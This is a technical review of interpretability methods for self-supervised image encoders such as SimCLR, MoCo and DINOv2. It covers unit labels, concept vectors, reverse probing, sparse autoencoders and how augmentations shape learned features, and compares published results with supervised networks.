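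In a ResNet, the ReLU gives those axes a special role, because it leaves the embedding with no negative coordinates. Rotating $(0,2)$ by 45 degrees gives $(-1.41,1.41)$, which the network can't produce. The only rotations and reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative are those that reorder the coordinates, which renumbers the units without mixing them. We therefore can't conclude that the units of a SimCLR encoder are arbitrary just because the coordinates of its projections are. (The protection is not complete, since real embeddings may fill only part of the non-negative region and so allow some other rotations.)

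A network's units can be special directions without matching concepts that people can name. Bau and colleagues tested whether they match in a supervised AlexNet by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer and running network dissection on the result. The rotated version had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the number fell gradually as they increased the rotation. The rotation lost no information, since a later layer could undo it, so the drop shows that single units in that network matched concepts much better than random combinations of units did. The same experiment could be run on MoCo without a new method. If rotation removed most of MoCo's detectors, its units would also be special in this sense. If it removed few, we would learn little from the unit labels about how the encoder organises information.

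The ReLU argument doesn't apply to vision transformers, whose embeddings usually have values of both signs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether the sign of a single coordinate can detect groups of ImageNet classes, such as primates or furniture, in DINOv2 and in a supervised transformer with the same architecture. It measured detection by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows six of the twelve groups.

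| Group | Best AUC, DINOv2 | Best AUC, supervised | Coordinates above 0.70, DINOv2 | Coordinates above 0.70, supervised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primate | 0.819 | 0.808 | 30 | 107 |
| Cat | 0.780 | 0.807 | 26 | 48 |
| Bird | 0.701 | 0.744 | 1 | 8 |
| Furniture | 0.749 | 0.729 | 2 | 6 |
| Dog | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0 | 8 |
| Food | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0 | 0 |

Nine groups in DINOv2 and eleven in the supervised network had at least one coordinate above 0.70. A group's best coordinate is often about equally good in both networks, but the supervised network has many more coordinates above 0.70. The median group has 3.5 in DINOv2 and 13 in the supervised network, according to the paper's full table (its text gives 5 and 12). The paper concludes that classification makes single coordinates more specific but does not create the underlying organisation.

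The first half of this conclusion is plausible, though the comparison favours the supervised network, which was trained to separate the classes that make up the groups. DINOv2 also learned from different images and from masked patches, so the gap can't be attributed to labels alone. As for the second half, an AUC of 0.70 is far from a reliable detector. If information about birds is spread over many coordinates, some random directions may also reach 0.70. Repeating the count after a random rotation, as Bau and colleagues did, would show whether the information is aligned with individual coordinates or merely present somewhere in the embedding.

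### Directions instead of units

Concept activation vectors can point in any direction, so using them avoids relying on the axes. Freiesleben explains that researchers find one by training a linear classifier to separate a chosen layer's activations for pictures with a property, such as stripes, from its activations for pictures without it. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector for "striped".

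If all the activations rotate together, $v$ rotates with them and separates the pictures just as well, so the rotation argument doesn't apply to this method. The first half of the method is as easy to use on SimCLR as on a classifier.

The second half tests whether the network uses the concept. For a classifier, it measures how much a class score changes as the activations $a$ move along $v$, given by $v\cdot\partial s_c/\partial a$. In the original experiments, this test showed that one classifier relied on red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. For an encoder, we have to replace the class score with another scalar, such as a probe's score or the similarity to a second image.

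With these substitutes, the choice of layer becomes important. At the embedding itself, the inner product with a second image changes at the rate

$$v\cdot\frac{\partial (h\cdot h')}{\partial h}=v\cdot h' .$$

This measures how striped the second image is and doesn't depend on the first image. For a linear probe, the result is $v\cdot w_c$, which is the same for every image and describes only the probe. To learn how the encoder uses stripes, we have to place the concept vector in an earlier layer, so that the gradient passes through part of the encoder.

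With few examples, it is also easy to find a direction that separates them without matching a concept. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 50 striped pictures from 50 others perfectly, and it can fit the same 100 pictures just as well if we label them at random. A concept vector is meaningful evidence of a concept only if it classifies new pictures better than a vector trained on shuffled labels.

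Even a vector that passes this test may have the wrong name. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection, so a vector for "basketball" might represent "orange" instead. With contrastive encoders, backgrounds create the same risk. If most of the fish pictures contain an angler, the fish vector may point towards people. Matching the two sets of pictures for colour and background helps, but the researcher has to anticipate the confusion. The method also can't discover concepts that people don't use, because someone has to supply the examples.

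### Predicting clusters from concepts

One can train a separate probe for each of hundreds of concepts and report each probe's accuracy. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, point out two problems with this. The accuracies can't be naturally combined into one number, because some concepts are harder than others, and an encoder may recognise a combination of concepts without separating its parts.

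Suppose an encoder puts red squares at $(0,1)$, red circles at $(1,0)$, blue squares at $(1,1)$ and blue circles at $(0,0)$. The four groups are distinct, but red lies at two opposite corners, so no straight line separates it from blue. A linear probe for "red" would fail, although the encoder distinguishes red squares from everything else.

Quantized reverse probing predicts in the opposite direction, from concepts to embeddings. The k-means algorithm first sorts many images into $K$ clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. A linear model then learns to predict each image's cluster $c(x)$ from $y(x)$, the list of concepts that apply to the image. In the example, the model could do this perfectly because colour and shape together determine the cluster.

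The score is the mutual information between the clusters and the concepts:

$$I(c;y)=H(c)-H(c\mid y),\qquad H(c\mid y)\leq \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(c(x)\mid y(x))\big].$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before we know its concepts, and $H(c\mid y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H(c\mid y)$ is hard to compute exactly, so the method uses the loss of the linear model $q$ on held-out images instead. With 1,000 equally common clusters, $H(c)$ is $\ln 1000$, or 6.91. If the model's average loss is 2, the concepts explain at least 4.91 of that. The score is a lower bound because a better model might have a lower loss. It also rises with the number of clusters $K$, so a comparison has to use the same $K$ for every encoder.

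Laina and colleagues used 1,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs. The concepts included the ImageNet labels and the predictions of other networks trained with labels to recognise objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and a few other properties, such as text and photographic style. The table shows some of their results, with scores out of 100.

| Encoder | Linear-probe accuracy | Reverse-probing score | Clusters predicted correctly |
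|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 65.6 | 51.4% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.7 | 55.3% |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.8 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 69.4 | 56.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 70.5 | 58.4% |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 71.5 | 59.6% |
| OBoW, ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 71.5 | 57.3% |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 | 76.2% |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 76.7% | 79.1 | 70.5% |
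| DINO, vision transformer | 78.2% | 81.5 | 73.0% |
| Supervised, vision transformer | – | 94.4 | 92.0% |

The reverse-probing scores follow linear-probe accuracy fairly closely, but DINO and SwAV, which had the best linear-probe accuracy among these label-free ResNets, scored lower than MoCo v3 and OBoW in reverse probing. Methods that use clustering during training, such as OBoW, generally scored higher than others with similar accuracy. That may partly reflect the measure, since k-means favors embeddings that already form clusters. Longer training could also move the two measures in opposite directions. For DeepCluster-v2, another clustering method, it raised linear-probe accuracy from 74.3% to 75.2% while the reverse-probing score fell from 70.9 to 69.4.

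The supervised networks' large lead is difficult to interpret because the test used the images they had trained on, the concepts included the labels they had learned, and the number of clusters equalled the number of classes. A network that only sorted photographs into the ImageNet classes would get a nearly perfect score. The test therefore partly measures how closely an encoder reproduces one set of human categories. Laina and colleagues also tested four label-free encoders on photographs of scenes from Places365 and found broadly the same ranking, but they did not include a supervised network. Adding one would show how much of its lead depends on ImageNet.

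Removing or adding groups of concepts gives more detailed results. The table shows how much the score changed when the linear model received one group in addition to the ImageNet labels.

| Encoder | ImageNet labels only | + Objects | + Scenes | + Materials | + Textures and colours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MoCo v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
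| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

A change can be negative because extra inputs sometimes make the linear model worse on new images. For the first version of MoCo, knowing the scene or material helped predict the cluster as much as knowing about other objects. For MoCo v3, scene and texture added little to the prediction once the ImageNet labels were known, even though the model was trained without labels. The old description of self-supervised networks as mainly texture detectors therefore fits MoCo v3's clusters badly. It might still fit some of the model's units, since k-means mostly picks up the largest differences between embeddings.

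Clusters can separate images that share an ImageNet label. MoCo v2 had two clusters that both matched the label "French horn", and the linear model distinguished them much better when its input also included whether the picture contained a person. This is consistent with the BiLRP maps in which people contributed most to the similarity of fishing photographs. A probe for "French horn" would not distinguish the two clusters.

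Reverse probing, in turn, can miss features that a linear probe would find. For example, if an angler fills most of a photograph, the species of the fish they are holding may move the embedding too little to affect which cluster the photograph belongs to. Reverse probing shows which concepts organise the embedding as a whole, which matters most for search and clustering, while ordinary probes show what a later classifier could extract.

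Like Network Dissection, reverse probing misses sensible groupings that aren't on its list of concepts. People can recognize some of them. In a 2020 study that Laina and colleagues describe, researchers showed people examples from groups that an encoder had formed without labels, and measured how well they understood what the examples had in common. The same test would work for the pictures that most activate a single unit. Running it on matched supervised and contrastive encoders, without telling people which was which, would compare their units more directly than an overlap score does.

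## Do sparse autoencoders find concepts in self-supervised encoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from the embeddings of many images, then represents each embedding as a sum of a few of them. Training uses no labels or class scores, so the method runs unchanged on SimCLR, DINO or a classifier. Concept vectors, by contrast, need labelled examples, and unit labels help only if single units have meanings. But naming the SAE's directions and checking the names still takes people, labelled images or another model.

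### Rewriting an embedding as a short sum

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the standard version, which has two layers. The first turns an embedding $h$ into activations $z_1, z_2, \dots$, most of which are zero. The second adds up the dictionary's directions in those amounts:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

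Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_k$. There are usually several times as many directions as the embedding has numbers. Training adjusts both layers to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives more zero activations and a worse reconstruction. A common variant, the TopK SAE, instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

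Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: $(1,0)$ for dogs, $(0,1)$ for beaches and $(0.6,0.8)$ for dogs on beaches. A photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding $(3.1,3.9)$. The activations $(3.1,3.9,0)$ reconstruct it exactly and sum to 7. The activations $(0,0,5)$ reconstruct it as $(3,4)$, with a squared error of 0.02, and sum to 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the losses are 0.70 and 0.52, so the single combined direction has the lower loss. With $\lambda=0.005$, they are 0.035 and 0.045, so the exact reconstruction has the lower loss.

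The penalty also sets a minimum size for a feature. If a property moves the embedding by a distance $m$, at right angles to all the other directions, the loss is lowest when its activation is $m-\lambda/2$, or zero if $m$ is below $\lambda/2$. Like reverse probing, an SAE can therefore miss weak features that a linear probe would find.

As with concept vectors, the choice of axes doesn't matter, because the dictionary can rotate with the embeddings.

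### Groups of classes in DINOv2

Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 network, whose training combined augmented copies with masked patches. They used ImageNet photographs without labels for training, and brought in the labels afterwards to test the directions. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that several breeds belong to "dog" and dogs belong to "animal". For each direction, the researchers computed

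$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of classes that activate the direction}}{\text{number of classes in the smallest WordNet group that contains them all}} .$$

If a direction activates on three kinds of whale and the smallest group that contains them has four classes, its coverage is 0.75. If it also activates on teapots, the smallest common group may have hundreds of classes, and the coverage falls almost to zero.

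| Features tested | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE directions | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

The SAE had eight times as many directions as there were units, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the SAE's rate, we would expect about 60 of the units to score above 0.99. At the rate for random vectors, we would expect fewer than one, so by this test the units were no better than random.

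Some of the 479 directions may simply detect one class, because any direction that activates on a single class has a coverage of 1. But in layer 36 alone, 90 directions with a coverage of 1 activated on several classes, including groups of whales, woodwind instruments and warships. DINOv2 was trained without class labels, so these directions are good evidence that an SAE can recover categories an encoder has formed by itself. They are rare, though, since only about one SAE direction in 1,000 passed the stricter cut-off.

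The test may also favour SAEs because a direction must be inactive for the classes outside its group to score well, and the sparsity penalty trains SAE directions to be inactive most of the time. DINOv2's own units are rarely zero. Giving each unit a high threshold, as Network Dissection does, would show how much of the gap comes from sparsity alone.

### Why a "bird" direction can miss chickens

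A useful dictionary might also have a hierarchy, in which a general direction for birds is active whenever a more specific one for chickens is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in six types of SAE. They trained the SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4, a language model that accepts images. They used 500,000 images to link two directions if one was usually active when the other was, then tested the links on another 500,000.

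Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. One difficulty was feature absorption, in which a specific direction takes over from a general one. In the photograph of the dog on the beach, for example, the "dog" direction had an activation of zero with the larger penalty. Absorption makes names misleading in a way that is easy to miss, because all the pictures that most activate a "bird" direction may show birds even though the direction may be inactive for chickens. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form, in which the general direction stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger.

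The results were similar for all three encoders, and the researchers conclude that the problems come mainly from how people train SAEs. This is mildly encouraging for our question because it suggests that absorption is not peculiar to self-supervised encoders, but the researchers did not test a supervised classifier.

The encoder affected what the directions grouped together. In CLIP, one SAE used a single direction for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, probably because captions use the word "pool" for all of them. An encoder trained only on images would not group them for this reason.

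### One dictionary for three networks

If we train a separate SAE on each network, direction 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to direction 500 in another. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) solves this by making several networks share one set of SAE activations. The three networks were DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained on images and captions), and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

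At each training step, the program picks one network $i$ at random and turns its embeddings of image patches into activations $z^{(i)}$. From these activations, it then reconstructs the embeddings $h^{(j)}$ of all three networks, each with its own set of directions. The loss adds up the three errors:

$$\sum_j\big\lVert h^{(j)}-W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}z^{(i)}\big\rVert .$$

To keep this sum low, activation 500 has to carry information about the same property whichever network it comes from.

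For each of the 6,144 entries in the shared dictionary, the researchers calculated an entropy that is 1 if the entry is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. If it is active equally often in two networks and never in the third, the entropy is $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.63. The entropies clustered around 1, with over 1,000 entries, and around 0.6. Few entries were below 0.2, so most were active in at least two networks.

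Some of the exceptions were active only in DINOv2. They responded to lines that converge on a vanishing point, tilted views, objects at different depths, uphill slopes and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these concepts to DINOv2's training, which rewards both agreement between different crops and prediction of hidden patches.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. DINOv2 trained on far more images than the classifier, which could also explain the difference. The entries' names come from looking at examples, and the classifier may still have the information even when an entry doesn't activate for it. Training a probe on each network to detect converging lines would test this directly.

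Thasarathan and colleagues also suggest that SigLIP and the classifier share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. On average, 34% of SigLIP's activations and 33% of the classifier's coincided with activations in both other networks, compared with 27% of DINOv2's. But this measure counts only patches on which all three networks are active, so it can't show what any two of them share.

### Comparing directions with annotated concepts

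*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on CLIP and a small DINOv2 network. It used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object.

The method matches each attribute with a small set of directions instead of one. Suppose ten photographs show a striped breast. One direction is active on five of them and on no other photographs. A second is active on four of the remaining five and on one photograph without a striped breast. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.67 for the first direction alone. It rises to 0.90 if we count the attribute as present whenever either direction is active.

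A large dictionary will contain some good matches by luck, so the researchers subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights from the trained SAE's score. On DINOv2, sets of up to three directions clearly beat this control in most configurations. Single directions matched the bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size, and the advantage of using sets was larger than on CLIP. Looking for one direction per concept would therefore underestimate what an SAE captures from DINOv2.

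A direction can still match a concept by accident. The four pictures that most activated one direction matched to "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, but one showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of COCO scenes. A good set of directions should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears.

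With TopK SAEs on DINOv2, directions responded best to the edited bird pictures when the dictionary had 256 to 512 entries. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the response to edits declined, though less than on CLIP. Another type of SAE, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, kept improving with size. The best size therefore depends on the type of SAE and on whether it is tested with annotations or edits.

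The directions were also less selective than ideal. Sets of directions matched to attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO, rates that Klotz and colleagues consider low. Faulty pictures may explain some of this switching, since people rejected about 11% of a sample of pairs of bird pictures that the automatic check had accepted.

### Can a description predict the activations?

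The main argument for SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an embedding is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, only a few of which are active at once, and each direction corresponds to something people can understand. The SAE training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the directions the SAE learns.

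Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, checked whether people could understand the directions anyway. They trained SAEs on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, and adapted a test from research on language models:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a direction, and writes down what they have in common.
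3. The language model uses this description to predict the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, from their captions alone.
4. The direction's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With shuffled captions, the average score was about zero, as expected. Sixteen people also did the task for two directions. Their scores for individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.13 to 0.87).

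The table gives averages over three image collections. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity among images that activate the same direction. A matching-pursuit SAE picks directions one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained.

| SAE | Active directions | Prediction score, DINOv2 | Prediction score, vision transformer | Monosemanticity, DINOv2 | Monosemanticity, vision transformer |
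|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

The SAEs' reconstructions all explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings, but none of the average prediction scores reached 0.5. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable directions, and that no single measure is enough to establish interpretability.

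I give little weight to the first two rows. An SAE with half its directions active is not sparse, and half is what we would expect from random directions. In the standard SAEs, a measure of similarity between the directions was the same to four decimal places for all three image collections, which suggests that training barely changed the dictionary. The matching-pursuit SAEs are a better test of the hypothesis, and they had the highest prediction scores. Scores can also be low because the captions leave out much of what is in a patch.

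Which network seems easier to interpret depends on the measure. DINOv2 has the higher prediction score in eight of the nine combinations of SAE and image collection, but the vision transformer has the higher monosemanticity score in all nine. Klotz and colleagues found a reason to distrust the monosemanticity score, which hardly changed on CLIP when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one. The score also depends on how similar an encoder's image embeddings are in general. Grandien and colleagues report an average similarity of only about 0.01 between DINOv2's image embeddings, which would lower its score whatever the directions represent. The two networks' prediction scores are nearly equal for the sparsest SAEs, so these results give no sign that SAEs work worse on DINOv2.

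### Changing a direction and looking at the result

Pictures that activate a direction often share several properties, such as a colour and a pattern, and people can't tell which of them matters. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the activation and turn the edited patches back into a picture. For a patch vector $h$ and direction $k$, the edit is

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k d_k .$$

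Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the direction's contribution, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles it. The formula keeps the original vector and adds only the intended change, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the picture.

To measure whether this helps, the researchers gave different kinds of evidence about 1,000 directions to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images. For each direction, the model had to choose which of two new photographs had the higher activation. The choice was hard because the two photographs had similar embeddings. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for DINOv3. Guessing would give 50%.

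| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Pictures with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Edited pictures raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet. Adding ordinary pictures with low activation helped more in every case and needs no image decoder. On all four collections, written descriptions did worse than pictures with high activation, so a short name for a direction probably leaves out some of what activates it.

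The researchers excluded directions with more than 20% of their activation on the background. This suits a study of bird species, but the background is one of the main things people want to check in a contrastive encoder.

### Would another training run find the same directions?

SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs can end with different dictionaries. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) calls its SAE directions "candidate" features because earlier research found that a direction can change between runs or mix several properties, and that one property can be split across several directions. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies that describe SAE features as unstable or fragile.

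There is little evidence on self-supervised encoders. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with SAEs trained separately on each network. They paired the directions and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. The match rate was 26% for DINOv2, 23% for SigLIP and 38% for the classifier, while random directions produced no matches. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so even matching directions can differ a good deal. The shared and separate SAEs were also trained with different losses, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from random initialization.

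Grandien and colleagues repeated their training on CLIP with three random starts. The number of directions in the TopK hierarchy hardly varied, averaging 2,120 with a standard deviation of 42, but similar totals don't show that each run found the same directions. A simple experiment is still missing, which is to train two identical SAEs on the same embeddings with different random starts and count the matching directions.

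An unstable dictionary can still be useful. One run might yield the features "dog" and "beach" for our photograph, and another the single feature "dog on a beach". Both would be correct, although they divide up the embedding differently. But because of this instability, no single dictionary can be treated as the definitive list of an encoder's concepts. The instability would be evidence of poor transfer only if it were worse on self-supervised encoders than on comparable classifiers.

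None of these studies can settle that comparison, because none includes a supervised encoder with the same architecture, training images and augmentations as the self-supervised one.

| Study | Encoders | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet | not matched; absent from the coverage test |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | DINOv2, SigLIP, vision transformer | not matched |
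| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, SigLIP, vision transformer | not matched |
| Klotz and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP | none |
| Grandien and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, Gemma 4 | none |
| Gu and colleagues | DINOv3, SigLIP 2 | none |

The table also doesn't include SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL or Barlow Twins. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have training objectives besides agreement between augmented copies of an image, and the other self-supervised encoders learned from text. SAEs can be trained on a purely contrastive encoder, but these studies don't show what concepts they would find.

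### Does anything depend on the direction?

A direction can be easy to name and still make no difference to the tasks engineers use the encoder for. For image search, we can test whether a direction matters by removing it, as we would a single unit. Subtracting $z_kd_k$ from an image's embedding lowers its inner product with a second embedding $h'$ by $z_k(d_k\cdot h')$.

To test whether later layers use a direction in an earlier layer, we have to edit it and run the rest of the network. Gu and colleagues chose patch directions that influenced a direction in the class token, then edited the patches along them. They report that the class-token direction responded more consistently than when they followed its gradient directly. This is evidence that the last layer uses those patch directions. But they used the gradient to select the directions, so we should expect some response. Edits of the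 same size along random directions would be a useful control.

Good reconstruction can't replace such tests. A ResNet's embeddings have no negative values, so a dictionary with one direction for each unit reconstructs them perfectly, even though we learn nothing new from it. A sparse dictionary with meaningful directions may also leave out important information. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either the original embeddings or the SAE activations, and also tested them on four datasets with different kinds of images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers gained or lost by using the SAE activations.

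| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Art and cartoons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

On DINOv2, the activations kept the information needed to classify photographs and sketches, but lost a good deal of it for art and cartoons. The SAEs learned their directions from ImageNet photographs, so they may have lacked directions for some features that DINOv2 uses to recognise a painted dog. An SAE used to explain an encoder's behaviour on X-rays or drawings should have such images in its training data.

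## How do features learned from augmentations differ from features learned from labels?

An interpretability tool may work correctly on both a contrastive encoder and a classifier yet give different results, because the two networks may have learned different features. A classifier has to keep the information that separates its classes. A contrastive encoder is trained on augmented copies of images, so it has to keep what the copies of an image share, and its loss is lowest if it drops what the augmentations change.

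### What the augmentations remove

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, gives conditions under which this happens. It treats an image as the output of a function $f$ applied to hidden variables, such as an object's shape, colour and position. The function is smooth and invertible, so the picture determines every variable. The variables fall into two groups. Augmentation leaves the content $c$ exactly as it was and may change the style $s$:

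$$x=f(c,s),\qquad \tilde{x}=f(c,\tilde{s}).$$

One augmentation need not change every style variable, since a flip leaves colours alone, but each style variable has to change in some of the copies. Training then looks for an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the outputs are evenly spread. InfoNCE approximates this loss. The positive pair supplies the first term and the negatives, if there are enough of them, supply the second.

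With unlimited data and as many outputs as there are content variables, any encoder that minimizes the loss outputs an invertible function of the content. Roughly, if the output changed with the style, the first term would be above zero, and if the encoder gave different contents the same output, its outputs would be less spread out than they could be. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each output matches a single content variable. An encoder could output shape plus size and shape minus size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect units with simple names.

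Suppose three equally common species of flower differ only in their petals. The first has five yellow petals, the second five purple ones and the third six yellow ones. If the augmentation replaces the colour at random, the number of petals is content and colour is style. The ideal encoder gives the first two species the same embedding, so no probe can classify more than two thirds of the photographs correctly. A network trained on the species labels has to keep both properties to distinguish all three species.

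Real colour jitter is milder: the recipe that Garrido and colleagues took from BYOL shifts the hue by at most a tenth of the colour wheel, which can't turn yellow into purple. In the theorem, small shifts are still enough to make the encoder match yellow with purple if flowers of every colour exist, because yellow has to match orange, orange has to match red, and so on round to purple. If no flowers have the colours in between, the encoder can keep yellow and purple apart. But the same recipe also turns each copy grey with a probability of 0.2, so in 32% of pairs exactly one copy is grey, and the encoder can't use colour to match them.

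The theorem also holds when style depends on content. If every six-petalled flower is yellow, a probe can predict "yellow" from the petal count even when the encoder has discarded colour. Finding colour with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents colour itself.

Cropping fits the assumptions less well than recolouring, because a crop can remove an object. An object that some crops leave out isn't content by the definition above, which may partly explain why SimCLR matched fishing photographs mainly by the people in them.

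### Do encoders really fail on flowers?

In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) compared a supervised ResNet-50 with six that learned from ImageNet without labels. One test labels each photograph with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding. Unlike a linear probe, this test can't give a weak feature more weight. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

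| Encoder | Flowers | North American birds | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 78.0 | 43.3 | 73.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 86.2 | 22.3 | 62.9 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 84.8 | 21.1 | 63.7 |
| SwAV | 82.2 | 15.7 | 61.1 |
| SimSiam | 80.0 | 15.2 | 53.7 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 14.0 | 54.6 |
| MoCo v2 | 74.5 | 15.4 | 58.6 |

Four of the six label-free encoders beat the supervised one on flowers, so training with colour jitter evidently doesn't ruin them for this task. Shape and texture may be enough to tell most species apart. The embedding may also retain colour information that the projection head removes, as it does with rotation information.

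The supervised network does far better than the others on birds. Gwilliam and Shrivastava argue that methods which learn to ignore colour are bound to do badly where colour is critical, and give bird classification as an example. The bird results fit this argument, but they could also reflect the labels. ImageNet's labels distinguish dozens of kinds of bird and hardly any flowers, so only the supervised network was trained to tell kinds of bird apart. Training SimCLR with and without colour changes, then testing both versions on birds, would show whether learning to ignore colour contributes to the gap.

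Whether an invariance helps depends on the task. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) finds that different tasks can benefit from opposite invariances, so the standard augmentations reduce accuracy on some of them.

### Easy features can crowd out others

According to the theorem, a perfect encoder keeps all the content. Real encoders may keep only some of it, because one easy feature can be enough to match the copies. Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets to study this problem, called feature suppression, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020). The first has handwritten digits overlaid on ImageNet photographs, the second has two digits of different sizes on the same canvas, and the third has photographs with added channels that encode a random number, which both augmented copies share.

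"Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses" reports that a few bits of an easily learned shared feature can weaken other features or prevent the encoder from learning them at all. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each photograph carries a random ten-bit number and the encoder reads nothing else. With 511 negatives, an average of 0.5 negatives share the positive's number. If the temperature is so low that only those negatives matter, the average loss is about 0.31, compared with $\log 512$, or 6.24, for an encoder that has learned nothing. Reading the number therefore removes about 95% of the loss, and recognising what the photograph shows can remove only the remaining 5%.

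Colour works in the same way. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour augmentation the encoder can match them by colour and learn less about objects. Colour jitter may make the encoder lose some information about flowers, but it would lose more if it could match crops by colour.

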